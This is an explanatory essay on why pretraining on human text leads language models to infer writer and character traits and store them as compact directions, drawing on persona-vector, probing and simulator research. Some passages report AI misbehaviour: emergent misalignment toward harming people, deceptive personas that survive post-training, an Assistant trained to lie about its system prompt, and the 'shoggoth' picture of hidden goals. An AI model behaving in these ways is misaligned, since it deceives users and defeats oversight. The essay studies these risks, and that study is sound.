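# Why pretraining on human-written text yields compact author and character variables in language models

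## What the claim is and the terms it uses

Large language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. What a person writes next depends partly on their character, so a model should predict better if it can estimate traits such as honesty or spite from the text so far. Several researchers think this helps explain why only a few internal quantities seem to represent broad character traits in trained models. People can measure and change these quantities.

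Suppose someone begins a web page about health by claiming that vaccines cause more disease than they prevent, then writes that most doctors recommend paracetamol for fevers. The next sentence could give the dose or warn that drug companies pay those doctors. Although vaccines have no bearing on how paracetamol works, the false claim helps predict the next sentence because it is evidence about the writer, who chooses that sentence.

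*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) starts by contrasting two sources on COVID vaccines. The US Centers for Disease Control writes that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe, while the conspiracy site InfoWars writes that contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Training data contains both kinds of page, with no label showing which is true. An earlier paper, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), uses the example of a writer who thinks rutabagas are sentient. To continue that writer's argument plausibly, a model needs to estimate what else such a person believes, even though hardly anyone holds that belief. The writer's other beliefs are an example of a latent variable, a quantity that the text never states but that helps explain it.

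### Prediction, base models and post-training

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the true token a probability of 0.5 pays about 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.05 pays about 3. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring down the average loss over a huge collection of documents. A model that could represent any function at all would reach the minimum, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains, by reproducing how often each token followed each string in the training data. That recipe is no help with the health page, whose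 exact wording has probably never appeared before. The model has to rely on regularities that carry over from one text to another, and the writer's character is one of them. (Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each sentence should shift the estimate.)

Developers call this phase pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may answer a question or carry on as though the question had opened a forum thread. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two common stages. The model learns to imitate example dialogues in supervised fine-tuning, and to favour the better of two candidate answers in preference optimisation. The claim is about what pretraining produces, so an experiment on a post-trained model supports it only indirectly.

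### Reading and changing a model's internal numbers

Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. For every token, a transformer carries a list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the list and adds its result back in, so at any depth the list is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the earlier layers have added. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

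A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so we can measure how far it lies along a fixed direction. If honesty has a direction, the residual stream should lie further along it when the writer seems more honest. The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes it as the view that models use vectors to encode concepts, ranging from simple concepts such as sentiment to complex ones such as truthfulness or political ideology.

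Researchers test for directions in two ways. They can fit a probe, a simple classifier that takes the residual stream as input and predicts a label, such as whether the writer is lying. Or they can steer, which means adding the direction to the residual stream while the model runs and watching what it writes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use this rule:

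h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, v is the direction, μ is the typical length of h, and c sets the strength of the push as a fraction of μ. To find v, the model is prompted to write text that shows a trait and text that shows its opposite. The difference between the average residual streams over the two sets is v, which is called a persona vector.

They did this for four traits, including malice and sycophancy, at many points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. This is good evidence that post-training did not create the directions.

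A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Steering shows whether pushing on it alters the output.

### Author, character and Assistant

An author variable is the model's estimate of a trait of whoever is writing the text. A character variable is its estimate of a trait of someone who speaks or acts within the text. The two can differ on the health page if the sentence about vaccines appears under the heading "Myths our patients ask about". The false claim then belongs to the people the writer is correcting, and a model that attributed it to the writer would predict the rest of the page badly.

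Fiction separates author and character more sharply. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some representation of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it, and also of the story's implied author, who may be describing David's dishonesty honestly.

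A persona is a bundle of traits that the model treats as belonging to one kind of writer or speaker. The Assistant is the persona whose replies a post-trained model produces in a dialogue with a user. Marks and his co-authors distinguish the Assistant from an AI assistant, which is the whole system that a company deploys. They think of the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the model generates.

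Some evidence suggests that models represent different people's states separately. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or the Assistant, and replacing the user and Assistant with generic named characters gave much the same directions.

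The same researchers looked for a persistent record of a character's emotional state, present at every token, and did not find a convincing one. Their emotion directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current text. The word "variable" should therefore not suggest a number that the model sets once and keeps. Although a trait such as honesty usually lasts longer than an emotion, the model may also recompute it, or retrieve it from earlier tokens, whenever it becomes relevant.

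The comparison of the Assistant with a story character also has limits. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) broke the residual stream of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, into thousands of features. When told to be a janitor or a dog, the model kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, but the characters in stories it wrote lacked that core. From the middle layers onward, the features that most directly bring out Assistant-like behaviour had no measurable presence in stories, though the researchers found only a handful of such features.

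### What "compact" means

Here, a trait is compact if a few dimensions are enough to capture it, the same dimensions capture it across unrelated topics, and changing them changes what the model does.

The usual test of whether a set of points varies along only a few dimensions is principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that a space of personas with as many dimensions as the residual stream would have no special structure of its own, but reports that 275 roles varied mainly along a handful of dimensions. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the leading dimension runs from evaluators and consultants to bards and ghosts.

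A different experiment tests whether a variable is shared across topics. Joshi and colleagues further trained Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on truthful answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On the remaining questions, which were factually unrelated, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers cut the rate to 10%. Part of the gain may be shallow because, as the researchers point out, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. The evidence for a shared variable is therefore stronger for untruthful training than for truthful training.

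The third condition requires steering. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity by how often the model chose it, on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

A trait can meet one condition and fail another. A model trained on a cookery forum, a tax forum and a motoring forum might learn three unrelated malice directions because malicious posters give themselves away differently in each. Pushing along the cookery direction would make the model recommend poisonous mushrooms but leave its tax advice sound. Malice in this model is causally effective but not shared. A second model might have a single direction that picks out malicious posters on all three forums,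 but only because they swear more than other people. Pushing along it would make the prose coarser but the advice no worse. A researcher using only a probe would wrongly conclude that malice is compact in the second model.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a result close to the second case, though for a reasoning failure rather than a character trait. Liu studied medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from them, and none improved its answers. The signal was weak, and it overlapped heavily with the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Steering along the shared part lowered the model's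 accuracy by 12 percentage points.

*Personality Latents* (2026) reports a different mismatch. Its method learns a short numerical summary of a person from that person's writing. A probe can find a direction in these summaries for each axis of the Myers-Briggs personality scheme, but these directions are not among those along which people differ most.

### The explanation as a chain of three claims

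According to this explanation, training a model to predict human-written text rewards it for inferring the traits of authors and characters. Human traits are correlated, so a few variables can describe much about a person. Training stores those variables as directions in the model's activation space.

Andreas states the first claim cautiously, writing that models sometimes infer "approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people in the text. These representations influence what the model predicts. This does not imply that the representations are small, and Andreas warns that the full set of a person's beliefs and aims is not generally small. A model could track thousands of separate facts about a writer and still predict very well.

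The variables can be compact only if the second claim holds. If people who lie about vaccines were no more likely than anyone else to lie about tax, a model could not replace separate variables for each topic with a single honesty variable. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) measured how traits go together using 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters from an online quiz. Each rating placed a character on a scale between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. For every pair of scales, they computed how closely the average ratings rose and fell together across 2,000 characters. They then extracted a direction for each of 385 scales from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and computed how similar the directions were to one another. The two patterns matched closely, with a correlation of 0.77. The model's two main axes were social warmth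 and intellectual competence, which psychologists had long ago identified in how people judge one another.

These ratings show that raters tend to see kind characters as more honest, not that kind people really are more honest. This may matter less than it seems for a model of text, since novelists and gossips presumably work from the same impressions. A bigger problem is that Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct is a post-trained model, and the researchers prompted it with the names of famous characters. Without the names, the correlation on a matched set of 220 scales fell from 0.775 to 0.635. That is still substantial, but it does not isolate what pretraining contributed.

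The third claim, about how the model stores the information, does not follow from the other two. A model could infer a writer's honesty, and honesty could predict much else about the writer, even if the model stored the information in a form that no single direction captures. Evidence that a model's output depends on the writer's honesty therefore supports the first claim but does not settle the third. A successful probe shows that some direction carries the information, but not that a few directions summarise a whole character.

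### Why it matters

The claim matters in practice mostly because of value dispositions, which are tendencies to favour some ends or conduct over others across many situations. Developers can monitor these dispositions if a few variables hold them. Marks and colleagues argue that when the Assistant deceives someone, the model should represent this much as it represents human deception in its training text. Developers could then use that plentiful text to build a probe for deception and run it on the Assistant.

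If one variable influenced many behaviors, a small change to it could alter all of them at once. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A shared variable for bad character would explain this. Shared variables would also make narrow corrections harder. If deference and warmth lay along one direction, a developer who tried to make a model less deferential might also make it colder.

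Marks and his co-authors also warn that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier for current methods to interpret than any the model learns from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers would keep finding familiar human traits in the Assistant partly because those are the traits their tools can detect.

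## Why predicting text rewards inferring who wrote it

Inferring a writer's character can lower a model's loss only where different kinds of writer would continue the text differently. Someone who has typed "paracet" is about to type "amol" whether or not they trust doctors, but the next sentence of a health page depends on who is writing it. Probability theory gives an exact measure of how much information about the kind of writer lowers the loss.

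### Text as a mixture of writers

Let z stand for the type of writer, such as honest or dishonest. The model never sees z, so the best it can do is average over the possible types:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ_z p(z | text so far) · p(next token | z, text so far)

The first factor is the probability that the writer belongs to type z, given the text so far. The second is the probability that a writer of that type would write this token next. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses the same formula and gives writing style as one example of z. The earlier *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used the idea to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. Its training text came from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes driven by an unobserved state, and the model implicitly inferred a hidden concept behind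 each prompt.

The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds for any way of sorting writers into types. It implies that a model with the lowest possible loss must give the same predictions as one that computes the two factors separately, but not that the model itself computes them separately.

Now suppose someone told the model which type of writer it was reading. The average loss of the best possible predictor is called the entropy, written H. Knowing z lowers it by an amount called the conditional mutual information between z and the next token:

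I(z; next token | text so far) = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | z, text so far)

This saving is never negative. It is zero when every type of writer that is still possible would continue the text the same way, and large when the type is uncertain and the possible types would continue it very differently.

### An honest writer and a dishonest one

Suppose that 90% of writers are honest and state truths 95% of the time, while the other 10% are dishonest and state truths 30% of the time. Suppose also that, for a writer of a given type, whether one claim is true is independent of whether the others are. If we don't know the writer's type, the probability that the first claim is true is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885.

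A dishonest writer is 14 times as likely as an honest one to make a false claim (0.70 against 0.05), so by Bayes' rule each false claim multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 14. These odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 14 to 9 after one false claim, and reach 196 to 9 after two. The table converts the odds into probabilities and gives losses in bits (base-2 logarithms), so predicting a fair coin toss gives a loss of one bit.

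| False claims so far | Chance the writer is dishonest | Chance the next claim is true | Extra loss from ignoring the writer | Saving from being told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.885 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 0.06 |

After two false claims, a model that ignores the writer still gives the next claim a 0.885 chance of being true. Its expected loss on that claim is 2.15 bits, which is 1.24 bits more than the 0.91 for a model that infers the writer's type from earlier claims. Telling the second model the writer's type would reduce its expected loss by only another 0.06 bits, because the type is already clear from the text.

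Each true claim divides the odds of dishonesty by about 3.2, so it takes more than two true claims to cancel one false claim.

Only about one document in twenty opens with two false claims. Keeping track of the writer saves about 0.10 bits on the third claim, averaged over every possible opening. About 60% of that saving comes from the documents that open with two false claims. The example also assumes that the model can recognise a false claim. A model that knew nothing about vaccines would have to rely on other evidence, such as the writer's tone.

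### Whether trained models update like this

Trained models do seem to revise their estimate of a persona in roughly this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, up to 128 yes-or-no answers from someone with a particular character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. Without steering, their formula for the result is:

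log odds of the persona = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. If α were zero, every example would add the same amount to the log odds, as every false claim multiplies the odds by 14 in the example above. In practice the evidence built up more slowly. With a further term for steering, the formula predicted held-out measurements with an average correlation of 0.98. However, a curve with several adjustable constants can fit many processes, and the starting odds in a post-trained model reflect more than its pretraining.

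A second result resembles the false-claims example, but involves arithmetic mistakes instead of dishonesty. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of the earlier answers in the record with wrong ones. They scored each turn on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not automatically produce a new one. Even so, the more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models showed the effect too, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not. The researchers suggest next-token training as the cause, since a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. The mixture formula predicts this effect if carelessness is a trait of the writer, though wrong totals might also reduce accuracy in some other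 way.

### What a summary of the past has to keep

To predict the next claim in the worked example, a model can forget the wording of the earlier claims and the order in which they came. It needs only one number, the probability that the writer is dishonest. Statisticians call such a summary a predictive sufficient statistic. A summary s of the text so far is predictive sufficient if replacing the text with the summary leaves the prediction unchanged:

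p(next token | text so far) = p(next token | s(text so far))

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) applies this idea to language models. A transformer computes its prediction from its activations at the latest token, so if the prediction is perfect, those activations must contain a predictive sufficient statistic. The researchers derived this statistic for three kinds of artificial data, trained small three-layer transformers on each, and used probes to look for it.

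Order doesn't matter in some sequences, such as repeated draws from a bell curve whose mean and spread are unknown. To predict the next draw, the model needs only the quantities used to estimate the curve, such as the average of the draws so far. Probes recovered these quantities from the transformer, even when the curve was centred far from those in training. To check whether the transformer had instead memorised every draw, the researchers probed its internal numbers at the tenth draw. The probe recovered the tenth value perfectly but gave only noisy estimates of the other nine.

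In a hidden Markov model, the unseen state changes from step to step, roughly as a character's mood might shift during a scene. Here the transformer needs a probability for each state the process might be in next. A probe recovered this estimate with 90.8% accuracy. One token later, when the estimate was out of date, a probe recovered it with only 66.6% accuracy but recovered the revised estimate with 86.5%. The transformer seems to have kept mainly what it still needed. (Zhang and colleagues also report accuracies of 53% and 60% for two related quantities, but both depend on a token the transformer had not yet read, so we should expect low figures.) *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a similar finding for other hidden-state processes.

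The remaining kind of data most resembles text by the honest and dishonest writers, because every sequence comes from one source on a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues used 784 rectangles and drew random points from inside one of them. The model needs a probability for each rectangle, though four numbers are enough to describe any one of them. The probe's accuracy ranged from 66%, with 20 points and rectangles of uneven widths, to 99.5%, with 50 points and even widths. When the researchers reduced the transformer's 128 internal numbers to two dimensions, the sequences were arranged by the position and size of their rectangles.

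An estimate of the hidden source, such as what sort of person is writing, can help a model predict the rest of the document as well as the next token. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) points out that a set of probabilities over hidden states implies a probability for every possible continuation.

However, sufficiency sets only a minimum on what a model must retain. The full text is itself a sufficient statistic, so an inefficient model could keep all of it without losing accuracy. A transformer can also look back at earlier tokens, so it need not carry a complete summary at every position. Nobody knows the true sufficient statistic for a human writer, so researchers cannot repeat the test exactly on ordinary text.

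### Why a few variables might be enough

Suppose a model has to predict twenty behaviours, such as citing a fake study, insulting a rival, dodging a question or owning up to a mistake. If the behaviours are independent, the model can't use one to predict another, so it needs twenty numbers to describe a writer. But if a single trait drives them all, one number holds most of the information the model needs.

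A simple case shows what lies between these extremes. Score each behaviour so that its variance is 1, and suppose that every pair of behaviours has the same correlation ρ. The single direction that captures the most variation then accounts for this share of the total:

share = (1 + 19ρ) / 20

The share is 5% when ρ is 0, the same as for any one behaviour. It rises to 24% when ρ is 0.2, about 53% when ρ is 0.5, and about 91% when ρ is 0.9. Even a modest correlation makes one variable far more useful than any other, but only a strong correlation lets that variable represent the whole character.

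A shared variable also reduces how much a model has to learn. To predict each behaviour from the others, the model could learn twenty connections, each linking a behaviour to the trait, instead of the 190 pairwise connections it would otherwise need. It could also use one behaviour to predict another even if it had rarely seen the two together, as when a false claim about vaccines changes its predictions about paracetamol.

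This depends on covariance in the text, meaning how strongly the behaviours go together in what people write. Next-token prediction does not by itself link dishonesty with unkindness. The ratings of fictional characters that Geng and colleagues analysed suggest that people expect some traits to go together, but the pattern may vary between kinds of writing. Confidence tricksters, for example, write warm and polite emails. In a collection of such emails, warmth would be evidence of dishonesty, and a model with a single variable for good character would predict the text badly. It would need at least one more variable, or some way to detect scams.

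Some evidence suggests that knowing a broad attribute of an author can be a poor substitute for knowing the individual. In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) took a model that summarizes each author from their earlier posts and trained it to also predict the author's age or openness to experience. The model got better at estimating both attributes but worse at tasks on single documents, such as detecting the writer's stance on an issue. The result covers only two attributes, so it does not rule out a compact description that uses others.

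### When the reward is small

The formula for the saving also shows that the argument is weak wherever the text already determines the next token or has already revealed whatever a label for the writer could add. This happens in many places. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a label in front of each document. They tested three kinds of label: the page's full web address, a score for educational quality, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format. Only the web address lowered the loss on the documents themselves. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, attribute even that gain to copying, since an address often contains words that appear on the page. The other labels came from classifiers that had read the same documents, so a model could probably infer them from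 the first few sentences. These labels described documents rather than people's characters, but a label for honesty might well be redundant for the same reason.

The reward also shrinks once the model has identified a specific author. If a column carries the name of a famous journalist whose habits the model has learned, a general estimate of the journalist's honesty adds little. Even without a name, text can reveal much about its author. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate model on each of several authors and attributed new texts to whichever model had the lowest loss on them, with perfect accuracy. Models that saw only content words, or only function words such as "of" and "the", still picked up patterns particular to an author. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato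 and colleagues, 2025) compared authors using the probabilities from a general language model, and the method worked better with larger models. A model that recognises individuals might therefore rely less on broad traits. But most people who write online are not famous, and a model may see only a page or two by each of them. General traits are likely to matter most for these writers, because the model has little other information about them.

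Finally, a trait might rarely change what people write. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tested classifiers that predict personal traits from writing. For age group, their average F1 score was only 0.351 (1 is perfect), and it dropped to 0.260 after a language model rewrote the texts. How much inferring a trait helps a model predict text therefore depends on the collection of text, and the benefit may fall as language models rewrite more of that text.

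Character may account for only a small part of what a model can learn from knowing the author. *Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that summarises a social media user's earlier posts and uses the summary to predict later ones. On 2,000 users absent from its training data, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word) was 26.1, compared with 48.5 for a standard model trained on the same posts. The difference is about 0.9 bits per token. However, the standard model processed one message at a time, so much of the gain could come from a user's favourite topics or from conversations that continued across posts. In the worked example, tracking honesty saves 0.10 bits on the third claim, or 0.005 bits per token if the claim is twenty tokens long.

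A model can learn to infer hidden properties of a text even when doing so barely lowers its average loss. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated artificial text from a grammar with five hidden settings, each with two options. Some models had to infer the settings from the text. Others saw labels for some or all of the settings in half of their training sequences, so they had less need to infer them. When tested without labels, the two groups had nearly the same average loss. But after five tokens, a probe could recover the settings from the internal activations of models trained without labels, while it did no better than chance on models that had seen three or five labels. Given five tokens to continue, the models trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, compared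 with 7% for those that had seen three labels and 0% for those that had seen all five. By 50 to 100 tokens, the gap in what the probe could recover had largely closed.

This is good evidence that models learn to infer hidden causes quickly because they need to predict. It also shows that average loss reveals little about this ability, since a model can be very bad at early inference with almost no increase in its overall loss. Results on real text fit this pattern less well. Fan, Hashemi and their co-authors used probes to read authorship, topic and quality from documents of up to 100 tokens, and the model trained without labels came last on all three. Their probes had much more text than five tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

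### Inference, storage and use

Training on prediction rewards a model for predicting as though it had inferred the writer's type, however it stores the result. In the worked example, a model could store the probability of dishonesty, the log odds, or separate counts of true and false claims. It could also store nothing and look back over the claims for each prediction. These methods all give the same predictions and therefore the same loss, so which one the model uses must depend on other factors, such as the design of the network or the way training adjusts its weights.

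The reward for inferring who wrote a text also does not ensure that a model can report what it inferred. *Represented but misread* tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell if a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well. The models did not separate them well when asked directly, and often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Pretraining rewards a model for using what it infers about an author to predict the next word, which is a different task from answering a question about that author.

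## Language models as simulators of authors and characters

Training a model to predict text rewards it for writing as though it had worked out who the author is. Since 2022, several researchers have developed this idea into a general account of language models, in which one model can produce the text of many different people without having a character of its own. The account suggests what a model needs to represent about people, but most versions leave open how the model represents it, and compactness depends on how.

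### Inferring the agent behind a text

Andreas starts from the belief-desire-intention model, a standard picture of human action. A person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. Together these lead the person to form intentions, such as the intention to warn other shoppers about a bad kettle. A collection of text then comes about in three steps, where ~ means "drawn at random from":

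beliefs and desires ~ p(agent)

intention ~ p(intention | beliefs and desires)

text ~ p(text | intention)

The training data contain only the text. Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of the distribution of texts that this process produces. The claim that models infer the hidden steps and use them to predict text needs evidence for both the inference and the use.

Some of that evidence comes from a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 neurons predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. So a single number captured the writer's attitude to a product, though such an attitude is much simpler than a character.

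Andreas also discusses an experiment on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. That share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories about unrelated matters. Neither of these prompts contained any answers, so the difference must come from what the model inferred about the person answering. Andreas concedes that such experiments reveal only "narrow slices" of an agent's state.

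### The simulator and its characters

A model trained on people who contradict one another has no obvious beliefs of its own. Andreas attributes beliefs only to the individual writers whom the model imitates. In 2022, online writers on AI safety made a similar point by distinguishing the model, which they called the simulator, from the people and things it simulates, which they called simulacra. They compared the simulator to the laws of physics. A student's wrong answer on an exam reflects the student's knowledge, even though the laws of physics govern the student's movements. A language model's wrong answer may likewise reflect the character it is simulating, and another prompt may produce a better answer.

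*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this idea with the game of 20 questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. The chatbot does not choose an object at the start, unless it writes one down somewhere. Each answer it gives fits its earlier answers and rules out more objects. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers just as well.

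Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work in the same way. The model maintains a probability distribution over possible characters, which narrows as the conversation continues. They call this a superposition of simulacra. In the mixture formula, it is p(z | text so far), where z is a whole character. They conclude that the base model has no authentic voice, so a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has found a character that the training text made available, not the model's real nature.

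A model that simulated only the author would predict text badly. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. A football reporter's next sentence, for example, depends on the score. They compare the training data to the view from a camera. The data include only text that reached the internet and passed the developers' filtering, and the model has to infer the state of the world that produced that text. They expect a capable model to simulate a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events more roughly.

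On this view, a prompt is also evidence about the world. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt stating that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family. If the model had information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake. The author's traits are therefore a small part of what a model has to infer, and they could be compact even if the rest were not.

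### An honest novelist and a lying character

Suppose a novel's narrator reports that Martin spent the afternoon at the racecourse, and that evening Martin tells his wife he was at the office. His claim is false within the story, which is strong evidence about Martin but very weak evidence about the novelist.

Suppose that honest and dishonest characters tell the truth at the rates given earlier for honest and dishonest writers, and that 10% of honest novelists' characters are dishonest, compared with 15% of dishonest novelists' characters. Martin's claim then raises the chance that he is dishonest from 10.5% to 62%, but raises the chance that the novelist is dishonest only from 10% to 12%. A model that treated the line as the novelist's own statement would put the chance that the novelist is dishonest at 61% and start to predict false narration.

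To avoid this mistake, the model needs more than two estimates of honesty. It has to track whose words it is predicting, which may depend on a quotation mark several lines back. It needs some record of what is true in the story to detect Martin's lie, and of what his wife knows to predict whether she will believe him. It also needs an estimate of the novelist's plans, since an author who lets the reader see a lie will often have someone discover it. If Martin narrates the novel, every sentence is his, and the model can learn about the novelist only from how the novelist treats Martin in the story.

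Marks and colleagues give an example in which the right attribution is unclear. A character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. If the author wants the character to be wrong, somebody may correct the mistake. If the author believes the claim, the narrator is likely to repeat it. The author might also be using the digits to send a coded message, and then the line reveals little about the character.

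Andreas gives a simple example in which a version of GPT-3 kept a character's beliefs separate from the narrator's. The model continued a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, Pat predicted that they would fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the narrator then explained why this was wrong. This is only one example, and the model had already been through some post-training.

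The model could keep author and character apart with a single honesty variable for whoever is speaking, re-estimating it when the speaker changes. The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 work partly like this, since they are not tied to particular people.

### The Assistant as a character

The Assistant is a strange character to simulate because almost nobody had written about such a character when developers first asked base models to play it. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers left the character badly underspecified, and that models have since filled it in partly from what people write about language models. One reader compared the task to playing an alien called a xyzzy, whose planet and climate you might know but whose favourite video games you would have to invent.

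Hubinger replied, in a comment on *the void*, that post-training largely determines which persona a model adopts. His toy model has one good persona and one bad one. Writing about misbehaving AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while post-training shifts them far more. Another reader objected that many characters, including deceptive ones, would behave well throughout post-training. Even strong post-training cannot separate characters who give the same answers, so which of them the model adopts may still depend on the pretraining text.

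The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the most explicit account of how the two kinds of training combine. It consists of four statements:

1. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas. The distribution includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates this distribution, and each training episode acts as evidence. If an episode pairs an input x with an output y, it adds weight to hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y, and takes weight from those that predict otherwise.
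3. The result is still a distribution over Assistant personas, so chance and the current conversation affect which one appears.
4. How the Assistant persona behaves is a key determiner of how the AI assistant behaves.

Read literally, the update is Bayes' rule:

p(persona | episodes) ∝ p(persona) × ∏ p(y | x, persona)

The symbol ∏ means that the probabilities for all the episodes are multiplied. A training example therefore matters for what it implies about the person who would give that answer. Suppose a developer wants the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to reply "I do not have a system prompt" would do this, but the reply is a lie, so the training favours personas who lie. Training it to reply that it cannot disclose the instructions also keeps them confidential, without favouring those personas.

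Marks and colleagues describe limits to the proposal. The Assistant need not be one consistent persona. Post-training can teach skills that no persona in the training text could have known, such as using a company's own format for calling software tools. The model can also stop playing a character entirely. For example, when a user asks an assistant to repeat one word many times, the output can eventually degenerate into something like raw training text.

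A stricter view, which they label "fine-tuning = conditioning" and consider somewhat too strong, treats the post-trained model as still purely a text predictor, but one that now assigns different probabilities to possible contexts. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, so the transfer looks more like matching by similarity than a careful update on evidence.

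The persona selection model can also be hard to test. Some readers pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the model's supporters could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment as easily as its presence. Supporters replied that the code in those experiments looked deliberately harmful. The two sides disagree about how often careless and malicious people write such code, and the theory makes a firm prediction only once someone has measured those frequencies in the pretraining text.

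### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the AI assistant could still surprise developers who fully understood the Assistant's traits. They describe a range of views that differ mainly over whether anything other than a persona pursues goals.

In one extreme view, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals, which need not resemble human ones, and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. In the opposite view, the model is like an operating system. It runs the simulation and has no goals, so anything goal-directed in its output comes from the characters.

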